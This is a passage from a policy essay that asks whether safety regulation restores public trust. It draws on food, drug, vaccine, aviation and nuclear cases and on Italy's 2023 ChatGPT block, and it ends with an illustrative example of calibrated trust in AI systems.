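The claim that regulation builds trust fits the 1891 law better than the more famous 1906 law. After the 1891 law, several countries lifted their bans and exports nearly doubled. But the law had to convince foreign officials, who had demanded an inspection service and could read the law's terms. Germany, which was protecting its own farmers, kept its restrictions. After the 1906 law made inspection stricter, exports fell by 41% over eight years and recovered only when Europe went to war. Newman blames *The Jungle* for the fall, though higher meat prices may also have put off foreign buyers.

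Newman gives no comparable series for domestic sales, which the novel affected first. Americans may well have gone back to eating beef because inspectors were watching the packers, but they may also have done so because they liked beef and newspapers had turned to other subjects.

### The drugs that the 1906 law failed to control

On the same day, Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which banned mislabelled and adulterated food and medicine from interstate trade. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, examined who wanted the law. They compared a 1903 Senate vote on whether to consider a similar bill with the Senate's February 1906 vote on the final bill. Between the two votes, the magazine *Collier's* ran exposés of patent medicines, unregulated remedies that often contained alcohol or opiates.

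In 1903, senators were less likely to support the bill if their state had a large patent-medicine industry or made blended whiskey, which the bill would have forced producers to label. By 1906, neither industry had a detectable influence, and support was higher in states where the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, was strong. Senators from states that made straight whiskey were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes in both years, which suggests that their distillers wanted to hurt a cheaper competitor.

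This analysis rests on two votes, but it supports Guitton and colleagues' argument that distrust helps to produce regulation. A before-and-after comparison of trust around such a law would be hard to interpret, because the scandal that led to the law had already lowered confidence, and some of that confidence would probably have returned without any law.

The Act was least effective against patent medicines, the products that had most alarmed people. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it in 1912, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, which they could seldom do. Law and Libecap conclude that the government never successfully regulated patent medicines under the Act. People worried about opium in cough syrup therefore had little reason to feel safer.

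Regulation worked better for food, largely because some producers wanted help. The Bureau of Chemistry, the small agency that became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advised firms on quality and certified products. From 1934, Gulf coast shrimp packed under its supervision carried a stamp to inform shoppers. Law and Libecap think such certification reduced buyers' uncertainty about quality, but note that few scholars have systematically studied the Act's effects on food and drug markets. Some producers sought the government's mark, which is some evidence that it helped sell goods.

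### Medicines: fewer new drugs, and perhaps more faith in them

In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibacterial drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a toxic solvent related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a 1938 law that for the first time required firms to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of European babies, Congress also required proof that a drug worked. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, so Congress was tightening a system that had just protected Americans. Marc Law adds that the official who held the drug back was worried about nerve damage and did not know about the birth defects.

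In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the costs and savings from the 1962 rules, which were meant to stop people wasting money on drugs that didn't work. He valued the effective drugs that never reached the market using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay for a product and what they do pay. He used experts' ratings of drugs to estimate how much waste the rules avoided. The loss far exceeded the saving, and the net harm was like a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

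Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that he also found the rules halved the number of new drugs each year, doubled the cost of developing one, and did not reduce the proportion that were ineffective. If he is right, the law gave patients no new reason to trust the drugs they took.

Peter Temin, another economist, objected that much of the fall in new drugs came before 1962. Marc Law reports that later work still found that requiring approval reduces the supply of new medicines, and that new drugs generally reached patients sooner in Europe than in the United States. Loosening the rules can reverse some of these effects. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, many more generic drugs entered the American market after the government eased the rules on them in 2017, and prices fell.

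Peltzman's calculation weighs good drugs lost against bad drugs avoided, so it leaves out any effect on people's willingness to take medicine at all. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter bases a defence of approval on this omitted effect. In *Confidence Games* (2010) he treats public confidence in the marketplace as a central goal of institutions and asks how regulation creates the markets it governs. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) model this idea with a regulator that admits a product only after unbiased experiments that everyone can observe. They ask whether such a rule raises consumers' confidence in a product they have not yet tried.

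A made-up example shows how requiring trials could raise doctors' confidence in new drugs. Suppose companies want to sell 100 drugs, of which half work, and a required trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. Forty-five working drugs and five useless ones reach the market. For a doctor who knows nothing else about a new drug, the rule raises the chance that it works from 50% to 90%. A doctor who would never prescribe at 50% might prescribe at 90%, so more patients could take new drugs even though only half as many are on sale. The rule also keeps five working drugs off the market, which is the kind of loss Peltzman counted.

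The example works only because the trial separates good drugs from useless ones. Peltzman found that the 1962 rules did not do this, since the share of ineffective drugs stayed the same. If he was right, doctors should still have put the chance that a drug worked at 50%, and any extra confidence would have been a mistake. So Carpenter's argument for the 1962 law depends on Peltzman being wrong about drug quality.

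Peltzman and Carpenter could both still be right about drug regulation in general. Peltzman measured the effect of adding a test of effectiveness to a system that had tested for safety since 1938. Carpenter's argument applies to approval as a whole, and nobody can compare post-war America with one where companies sold drugs unchecked. The model shows that approval could create confidence but does not measure how much patients had.

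### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. Inspectors had visited kitchens before, but diners couldn't easily see the results. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue began to depend on how clean they were. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie argued that people switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so kitchens must also have improved.

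Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and concluded that the health result does not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the cards appeared. When it ended, illness fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. If the health result had held up, the cards would be the best example of a rule that worked as its supporters hope, with a safer product, informed buyers and fewer people in hospital.

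Comparing with the whole state made the grade cards appear to have ended that outbreak. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues ran the same test on the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had also introduced grades, and found the same "effect". They also warned that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. Chance alone can therefore easily produce an apparent effect over a short period, and a method strict enough to avoid this would miss even a large real effect.

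Jin and Leslie defended their finding in a 2019 reply. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to the rest of California, but they conceded that the gap was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and was statistically insignificant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. The cards could still have worked if they also improved kitchens elsewhere in Southern California, for example because restaurant chains raised their standards everywhere. But the outbreak alone could explain the same pattern, so the evidence that grading kept people out of hospital is weak.

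The dispute about hospitals does not affect the finding that diners responded to the grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a similar response in San Francisco. After the city's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, intentions to buy from restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

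In both cities, the clearest effect was that people chose restaurants with clean kitchens over those with dirty ones, as in Pfeuffer's experiment with red, yellow and green labels. Neither result shows that people ate out more. The value of a grade also depends on the quality of the inspection behind it. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found flaws in the design and practice of restaurant grading.

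### Labels on genetically engineered food

Many producers and scientists feared that buyers would take a label saying "genetically engineered" as a warning. Vermont, the only American state to require such labels, provided a test. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) used more than 7,800 survey answers to compare changes in attitudes there with changes in the country as a whole. Opposition to the food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country.

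This is one of the few studies of a real labelling law with both a before-and-after measure and a comparison group, but it has two weaknesses. First, the labels were compulsory only from 1 to 27 July 2016, when a federal law replaced Vermont's, according to IFT, the professional body for food scientists. Second, the two surveys asked different questions. Vermonters rated their opposition on a five-point scale, while the national sample rated its concern, according to Purdue University's *Ag economists*. The comparison is valid only if opposition and concern would have moved together without the law. If a news story made people everywhere more worried but no more opposed, the comparison would make the labels look more effective than they were.

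The Vermont result is still evidence that disclosure rules don't always frighten people. Kolodinsky called the state a traditional hotbed of opposition to genetically modified food, so most people there had already heard the case against it and learned from a label only that a company was admitting what it sold. This fits the expectation that a disclosure rule damages trust mainly among people who had never thought about the risk.

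This kind of label gives no information about safety, so the Vermont study is better evidence for AI transparency notices, like the ones South Korea now requires, than for testing or licensing rules. It suggests that people who already distrust a product may resent it less when its makers have to be open about it, though it measured attitudes, not purchases.

### Infant formula in China after 2008

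The longest record of lost confidence comes from China. Some dairy farmers and suppliers had been adding melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to watered-down milk because the standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen. In September 2008 the government announced that 22 companies had sold contaminated infant formula. About 300,000 babies fell ill and six died, according to *Has China's dairy market recovered from the 2008 melamine scandal?* (Wang, Murphy and Zou, 2026).

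The state responded severely. Courts sentenced some of those responsible to death. The Food Safety Law of 2009 tightened standards for production, testing and recalls. *The Influence Mechanism of Reputation Information on the Formation of Safety Trust* counts more than 30 policies and standards that followed. In January 2018, a new rule cut the number of registered formulas from more than 2,000 to under 1,000 so that officials could keep track of them (Marketplace, 2018).

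Many Chinese parents avoided domestic brands of infant formula for about a decade after the 2008 milk scandal. *Evidence from a Choice Experiment in Consumer Preference towards Infant Milk Formula* reports that domestic producers' market share fell from 60% in 2008 to 40.7% in 2017, while imports rose about sevenfold. BloombergQuint's *China's Lethal Milk Scandal Reverberates a Decade Later* found that Nestlé's share had quadrupled by early 2019. It quoted a Beijing mother of two who would not consider a domestic brand, although China's rules on milk powder were by then in line with international ones.

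Foreign formula would have gained customers even without a scandal, because lower import duties made it cheaper. China charged a provisional duty of 5% on formula instead of the usual 15%, and trade agreements cut it to zero for New Zealand and Australia. Evidence from the wider milk market also supports the distrust explanation. China's milk production grew by 2.3 million tonnes a year from 1995 to 2008, then did not grow for ten years. Wang and colleagues call the scandal very likely the main reason, but they have no comparison group and warn that they left out many other influences.

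Wang and colleagues, however, found no statistically significant slowdown in total dairy consumption. Buyers replaced Chinese milk with foreign milk, and the share of its dairy products that China produced fell from 91% in 2008 to 63% in 2021. Lost trust moved customers to other producers, which was possible because foreign milk was available. Supporters of the trust claim worry about a different effect, that a scandal would reduce the use of AI as a whole.

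Buyers were selective about the alternatives they chose. Just Food reported that the market share of Ausnutria, a Chinese company that advertised its Australian ingredients, rose to 6.8% over four weeks in 2008, from 2.6% in the same weeks of 2007. A study cited by Wang and colleagues found that consumers came to trust the government and outside inspectors more because of their role in food safety, but still distrusted farmers, processors and shops. So stricter regulation can raise trust in the regulator without raising trust in the product, which is the kind of trust that AI adoption needs.

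An official mark can keep some of buyers' trust, at least for a while, after it has failed. Before 2008 the Chinese state had given certain brands a title that exempted them from inspection. Jin, Lin and Yao, in *Do Consumers Trust the National Inspection Exemption Brands?*, surveyed 1,228 mothers just after the poisonings and found that they still preferred brands with the title, even though some of the firms involved had held it. The preference was especially strong among highly educated mothers.

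Chinese baby milk brands eventually recovered. The market-data company Statista puts their share at 53% in 2020, ahead of foreign brands for the first time since 2007. A 2020 South China Morning Post article, *China’s parents haunted by melamine baby milk scandal still favour foreign brands*, gives 44%, so the two sources probably define or date the share differently. The article credits the recovery to one company, Feihe, which was not involved in the 2008 scandal. *Mediating Roles of Perceived Quality and Perceived Behaviour Control* instead credits 15 years of government effort.

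Both accounts may be partly right, and time probably helped too, since someone who had a first baby at 28 in 2020 was 16 when the scandal broke. The sharpest improvement came soon after the 2018 registration rule and during a pandemic. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

### What went with recovery

The table sets these cases side by side.

| Case | What the rule added | What buyers did | Comparison group |
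|---|---|---|---|
| US meat exports, 1891 | Federal inspection | Exports nearly doubled by 1900 | None |
| US meat exports, 1906 | Compulsory inspection and sanitary rules | Exports fell 41% by 1914 | None |
| US medicines, 1962 | Proof that drugs work | Confidence not measured | Other countries, in later work on the supply of drugs |
| Los Angeles restaurants, 1998 | Grades in the window | Began to favour cleaner kitchens | Rest of California, for hospital admissions |
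| Vermont food, 2016 | Disclosure labels | Opposition fell 19%, purchases not measured | National sample |
| Chinese formula, from 2009 | New standards, heavy penalties, fewer products | Domestic share recovered after about 12 years | None |

Buyers responded fastest when the rule showed them a result as they were choosing, as the restaurant grades did. Inspection alone has a mixed record. It coincided with recovery in the 1890s, when foreign governments had asked for it and could judge it, but not after 1906. Heavy penalties did not bring Chinese parents back within ten years, though the distrust might have lasted longer without them. Where confidence had fallen furthest, recovery took most of a generation and came partly through a company with a clean record, which a law cannot provide.

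The restaurant and Vermont studies had comparison groups, but none of them followed buyers through a collapse in demand and a recovery. Demand did collapse in the American meat trade and the Chinese formula market, but the rule in each case applied to everybody at once, so there was no similar group of buyers without it to compare. Food and medicine laws therefore provide good evidence that visible information changes what people choose, but not that safety regulation restores lost trust.

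## What visible action and failure by regulators do to trust

Few people read safety laws, but millions hear when a regulator halts a product or is found to have missed a danger. Knowles and Richards wanted withdrawals of harmful AI systems publicised, but had no data on whether this reassures anyone. Something close to a test came in 2021, when regulators publicly halted two Covid-19 vaccines and then let most countries resume using them. Many people decided that the halted vaccines were unsafe, but vaccination as a whole suffered little. People who already trusted the authorities reacted very differently from people who did not.

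### Why bad news may count for more

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He described a study in which 103 students imagined 45 news reports about a large nuclear power plant near their homes and rated how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in the people running it. Bad news, such as falsified records, had far more effect than good news, such as careful staff training. The only good news that had much effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

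Slovic offered several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to build. Failures are usually specific events, while good management mostly means that nothing goes wrong. People also find bad news more believable than good news, and those who distrust an organisation tend to avoid contact that might change their minds.

If Slovic is right, a regulator that reports its findings honestly can lose public trust even when most of them are good. Suppose each reported failure lowers trust by five points and each clean inspection report raises it by one. A regulator that publishes four clean reports for every failure would lose one point for every five reports. Stricter inspection would make this worse at first, because inspectors who look harder find more faults.

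The study has weaknesses, though. The students predicted their own reactions to invented news, and nobody measured their trust before and after real events. The bad reports also described serious misconduct, while many of the good ones described things people expect from a nuclear plant anyway, so the two sets were not equally strong. Many Americans already feared nuclear power, so the effect of news about a less feared product might not be so lopsided.

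*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested the idea in two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply. Trust depended on whether the news was good or bad, but also on how much people already trusted the industry in general. Established trust tends to survive new information, so the same report can badly damage one organisation's reputation and barely affect another's. Evidence from the vaccine pauses supports this.

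### America pauses the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause in US use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six people who had received it developed a rare type of blood clot. The agencies reviewed the evidence and ended the pause ten days later.

Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine dropped at once. *Public confidence in Johnson & Johnson vaccine plummets after FDA pause* (Hogberg, 2021) reported a YouGov poll in which the share of people calling it safe fell from 52% to 37%. *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* (Hamel, Lopes and colleagues, 2021) found that 46% were confident in its safety, compared with 69% for each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Some of the worry spread to those vaccines too. Among people not yet keen to get any COVID-19 vaccine, the share worried about serious side effects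 rose from 70% to 81% in a month.

Few people gave up on vaccination, however. In the same poll by Hamel and colleagues, 9% of unvaccinated adults said that the news had put them off the Johnson & Johnson vaccine only, and 7% said it had put them off all of them. The share of adults who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible still rose, from 61% in March to 64% in April. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* interviewed some people both before and after the pause. Their hesitancy fell slightly, largely because a fair number of the people who were hesitant in early April had been vaccinated by the end of the month.

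*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this, but its trend covers only unvaccinated Americans. Keen people were leaving that group to get vaccinated, which made it more hesitant even if nobody changed their mind. The share of the group who were hesitant or opposed rose by 0.7 percentage points a day in the two weeks before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then stopped rising. A rough correction using the paper's figures puts hesitant people at about 42% of everyone surveyed, vaccinated or not, before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards.

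The same researchers asked people how the pause had affected their trust in the vaccine safety monitoring system, and asked the unvaccinated whether it had changed their willingness to take a different Covid-19 vaccine. The answers depended mainly on whether the respondent trusted the CDC.

| Effect that people reported | Trust the CDC | Do not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in safety monitoring | 46.6% | 19.1% |
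| Less trust in safety monitoring | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| More willing to take another vaccine | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| Less willing to take another vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |

Across all respondents, 33.9% said the pause had raised their trust in the monitoring system and 40.1% said it had made no difference, which leaves about 26% whose trust fell. More people gained trust than lost it, contrary to what Slovic's finding would suggest. One reason may be that a pause reflects well on the people checking the product, even though it is bad news about the product itself. However, respondents were reporting their own change in trust, just after reading a short description of the pause.

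### Europe suspends AstraZeneca

Most European governments had made a similar decision a month earlier, suspending AstraZeneca's vaccine in the first half of March 2021 after reports of rare blood clots. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risk, and most of those governments resumed using it within days.

Because some countries suspended the vaccine and others did not, researchers could compare them. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of 35,390 people in 28 countries and found that hesitancy rose by 6.8 percentage points more in the countries that suspended it. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) appears to have used the same survey but compared answers from week to week. It found a rise of four points, which mostly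 faded after a week. The rise came almost entirely from people with low or middling trust in science, while the most trusting third hardly reacted.

The survey recruited people through Facebook advertisements, so it may not represent Europeans in general. Agosti and colleagues found that trust in governments, the EU, drug companies and health systems had been falling for weeks and reached its lowest point a few days before most countries acted, which suggests that the suspensions did not start the decline. Trust then levelled off or rose slightly. News about clots was probably already reducing trust, though this timing can't show whether the suspensions or the EMA's verdict stopped the decline.

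The EMA's announcement seems to have helped a great deal. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey shortly before the agency's press conference with those who answered shortly after it, since little else should have differed between the two groups. Willingness to be vaccinated, which had been collapsing, jumped by almost 50 percentage points. That estimate is based on only 128 people who answered close to the press conference, and the true jump could be anywhere from about 21 to 83 points. Governments also brought the vaccine back within hours, so nobody can separate the effect of the announcement from that of the governments' decisions.

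Few of these swings in opinion show up in vaccination numbers. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. Uptake of a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine was 0.5% lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be chance. Vaccines were scarce that spring, so a small drop in demand might not have changed how many people got a dose, although Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply. They also point out that people in the other nine countries had heard about their neighbours' suspensions, which would make any real effect look smaller.

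*Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* (Deiana, Geraci and colleagues, 2022) found that after Italy suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine, Italians received 60% fewer AstraZeneca injections than the earlier trend implied, while Pfizer injections did not fall in the same way. In the Netherlands, *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) found no change in people's general intention to be vaccinated, but trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

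As with Chinese infant formula, people mostly moved to a substitute, so total use held up. Pausing one AI product might similarly send its users to a competitor.

### Openness that costs use and earns trust

A regulator that wants people to use a product may be tempted to play down its faults. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested the effects of doing so in experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danish and half American. Participants read descriptions of a vaccine that were either specific or vague, and either favourable or not.

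In experiments, being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance also lowered acceptance, and it fed conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that hesitancy caused by openness is based on reasons, which the authorities can still discuss with people. He expects the trust to help later, when people need another dose or face another health crisis. The experiments did not follow people long enough to test that.

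This result is awkward for the claim that safety regulation builds the trust AI adoption needs, because the same message raised trust in the authority and lowered people's intention to use the product. An AI regulator that published a frank account of a chatbot's failures might become more trusted while the chatbot lost users. That would be a good outcome if those users had been relying on the chatbot for things it did badly.

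Admitting doubt does not always earn trust, though. In 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism from saying there was no link to saying that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, some of whom read the old or the new version. Those who read the new text saw vaccines as riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the health authority less. The drawbacks in Petersen's experiments were those of the vaccine being described, whereas the CDC's new text cast doubt on something that scientists broadly agree about. A regulator that announces vague worries about AI without evidence could likewise reduce both trust and AI use.

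### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators spotted a rare problem with the vaccines within weeks, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 with a serious flaw. The plane's new engines made it less stable, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down without the pilot's involvement. The software relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor was wrong, it could activate when it should not. The FAA missed the flaw because it relied heavily on Boeing's test flights, according to *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025).

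Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying after the first. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second, and the FAA was among the last to act. The FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. Regulators in Europe and Canada, which had grounded the plane before the FAA did, also made their own decisions about when to clear it, and approved it two months after the FAA.

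Travel Weekly reported a survey of 2,000 American travellers in which 70% said they would hesitate to book a flight on the Boeing 737 MAX and 40% said they would rather pay more to fly on another plane. Only 14% said they would fly on the MAX within six months of its return to service.

The limited evidence from actual flights shows little avoidance of the MAX. The Brazilian airline Gol was the first to bring the plane back, in December 2020. The Independent reported that Gol filled 81% of its seats that month, one percentage point fewer than a year earlier, with no apparent resistance to the MAX. That figure also covers Gol's older 737s, and the airline was running about a third fewer flights, so the figure could hide some reluctance.

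The pandemic also makes a clean test impossible. In December 2020, Reuters' *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on* reported that demand for air travel was around 30% of its 2019 level. The poll in that article found that many passengers knew less about the crashes than before but became wary when reminded of them, and that price still mattered most in choosing a flight. Low fares may also have hidden some of the fear. Before the plane's return, INFORMS (2020), a society for operations researchers, pointed out that airlines' pricing software would cut fares on any MAX flight that people avoided, filling the seats anyway. It added that passengers' resistance to the DC-10, after a crash in Iowa in 1989, had practically disappeared by the end of that year.

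Passengers went back to a plane that the regulator had wrongly approved, and they went back faster than they had predicted. Their return doesn't show that they had forgiven the FAA, since few people check the model of their plane and many who do have no convenient alternative. But the scrutiny did reassure some passengers. One told Fortune (2020) that after so much of it the MAX had "got to be safer than other planes". She also said that she trusted the airline industry because of its overall record, which two crashes had not undone. *New Information and Social Trust* would lead us to expect this, since decades of safe flying had built up a great deal of trust among passengers.

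### Mad cow disease and Three Mile Island

British food regulators had to recover from a much worse failure. Through the early 1990s ministers assured the public that beef from herds with "mad cow" disease was safe to eat. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people, as a fatal brain illness that has since killed more than 170 in Britain. The ministry responsible for food safety was also responsible for supporting farmers, so many people concluded that it had protected farmers rather than the public.

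Parliament's main remedy was a new regulator, the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000. It worked at arm's length from ministers, with a duty to protect consumers and the right to publish its advice. This reform addressed the suspicion that the regulator served the industry. If Devine and colleagues are right, greater competence alone would not have removed that suspicion.

The agency's effect on demand is harder to judge. British households had largely returned to beef before it opened, helped by low prices while other countries banned British exports. As with American meat after 1906, buyers' return is weak evidence of trust in the inspectors. Public trust in the agency is better evidence of what the reform achieved, but there is no equivalent measure from before 2000, when the agency did not exist.

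Even a thorough regulatory response can fail to restore public acceptance, as happened with nuclear power in the United States. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but the inquiry strongly criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well as the plant's operators. The commission then tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Before the accident, more Americans favoured building new plants than opposed it. Opponents became the majority in the 1980s, and the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl hardened their opposition.

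The stricter rules may have made reactors safer without people noticing. People could see new violations and costly repairs in the news, but not any accidents the rules prevented, an imbalance Slovic described. The collapse in orders for new reactors is weaker evidence of lost trust, because American utilities had begun canceling orders before the accident as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast.

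People can also refuse a nuclear plant by voting, protesting or going to court, without giving up electricity, but they can't easily refuse a type of aircraft this way. Much of the AI used in banks and public offices is like the nuclear plant in this respect.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

The best-known case of a regulator halting an AI product came under privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for training on such data and no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check.

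Many Italians tried to get round the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found a significant rise in the use of tools such as Tor that bypass internet restrictions. It also tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the drop to the time people spent getting round the block.

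Later estimates of the damage vary. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in Italian developers' productivity at 8.7%. It notes that this average includes people who kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, so the loss for those who were cut off was larger. If a third of the developers had bypassed the block, for example, the others' productivity would have fallen by about 13%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced developers at first produced more and better code during the block, which suggests that some had been relying on ChatGPT to little benefit. The studies agree that a good number of people wanted the product back at once, which matters more for trust than their disagreement about the damage.

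These users had just learned from an official body that ChatGPT was handling their data unlawfully, and it did not put them off. They may have trusted OpenAI more than the authority, or distrusted both and found the tool too useful to give up. None of the three studies measured trust, so they don't show which explanation is right, or whether OpenAI's changes reassured more cautious Italians who had stayed away. People who write code on GitHub every day are also among the least likely to need reassurance.

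Nobody has yet been able to repeat the vaccine studies with an AI law, because regulators in the EU and South Korea have barely begun to enforce theirs. When one halts a well-known product, researchers will need a survey that is already running, as Albanese and colleagues had, because trust may fall and recover within two weeks.

### When a pause reassures and when it alarms

The strongest evidence concerns how much people trust the regulator beforehand. In Salmon and colleagues' survey, among respondents who trusted the CDC, the pause raised trust in safety monitoring for more people than it lowered it for, by a margin of 33 points (46.6% minus 13.3%). Among those who did not trust the CDC, the margin was almost the same in the opposite direction. With margins like these, a pause raises trust for more people than it lowers it for only if about half the public or more already trusts the regulator.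 The survey's overall results imply that about 54% of respondents trusted the CDC.

Many AI regulators would start from a worse position. In the survey in Stanford HAI's report, only 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. If Americans reacted to a pause of an AI product as they did to the vaccine pause, about 12 more people per hundred would lose trust in AI oversight than would gain it. In Singapore, where 81% trust the government to regulate AI responsibly, about 21 more people per hundred would gain trust than lose it. Trust in a health agency differs from trust in a government's handling of AI, so these numbers are only a guide to the direction of the effect.

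A quick and definite verdict also seems to help. The American pause lasted ten days and most of the European ones about a week, and each ended with an agency announcing what it had concluded from the evidence. Who finds the problem probably matters too. The vaccine agencies could present their pauses as the safety system working, because they had acted on a handful of cases. British ministers could not make that claim about beef, nor could the FAA make it about the MAX after a second crash, when most other countries had already grounded the plane.

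Even a well-run pause, like a new law, can alarm people who were not worried before. In Salmon and colleagues' survey, vaccine hesitancy among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents was falling before the pause and rose during it. In Hamel and colleagues' poll, 39% of unvaccinated Hispanic women said the news had changed their mind about getting vaccinated, about twice the share among all unvaccinated adults. The pause came while the vaccination campaign was still persuading these groups.

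AI regulators may also find it harder to declare a product safe. The EMA could count clots among millions of vaccinated people, and the FAA could test a specific change to one piece of software. But a company may update a chatbot many times a year, and a fault that engineers have trained out of one version can come back in another. A regulator that declared a chatbot safe after a ten-day review would risk its reputation on a system that might be different a month later.

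## Whether trust matches real risk once rules exist

A rise in trust is a success for the people who use AI only if the systems deserve it, but supporters of the trust claim usually count any rise as a success. A rule can make people trust AI more without helping them tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, and a survey about "trust in AI" would not reveal the problem. This has already happened with websites, where untrustworthy firms could easily get a privacy seal. The EU's AI Act will rely on a mark that most companies award themselves, though they risk fines for abusing it.

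### More trust, or better-placed trust

Suppose four AI systems give the right answer 60, 70, 80 and 90 times out of 100. Users know nothing about them and trust each one at 50, meaning they expect 50 right answers out of 100. An independent tester then labels the two best systems, which raises trust in them to 70. Trust in the other two falls to 45, because people take the missing label as a mild warning. In a second market there is no testing, and the makers of the worst and the best systems give themselves the same label.

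| Reliability of the system | Trust without labels | Trust when a tester labels the best two | Trust when the worst and the best label themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 45 | 70 |
| 70 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 80 | 50 | 70 | 45 |
| 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Average: 75 | 50 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

Average trust rises by 7.5 points in both markets, but only the tested label produces calibrated trust. With that label, the line that best fits trust against reliability has a slope of 1, so each extra point of reliability goes with one extra point of trust. The slope is 0 with the self-awarded label, so how much people trust a system gives no indication of how reliable it is.

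Adoption figures would not show the difference either. If people use any system they trust at 60 or more, nobody uses AI before labelling, and two systems gain users under each kind of label. But users of the tested systems get a wrong answer 15 times in 100 on average, and users of the self-labelled ones 25 times.

The level of trust matters as well as the slope, because people can rank systems correctly and still trust all of them too little. This happens in the example even with the tested label. The average gap between trust and reliability is 25 points without labels, 17.5 with the tested label and 22.5 with the self-awarded one. The self-awarded label brings trust a little closer to actual reliability only because people started out too pessimistic. This is the best case for reassurance without testing, but such reassurance sends as many people to the worst system as to the best.

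If people trust AI too much at first, a rule that informs them accurately should lower their trust. Suppose users had trusted all four systems at 80, and the tester's label moved them to 60, 60, 85 and 85. Average trust would fall to 72.5, but the average gap between trust and reliability would shrink from 10 points to 5. A minister who had promised that the rule would build trust would have to report that it had failed, even though it had made trust more accurate.

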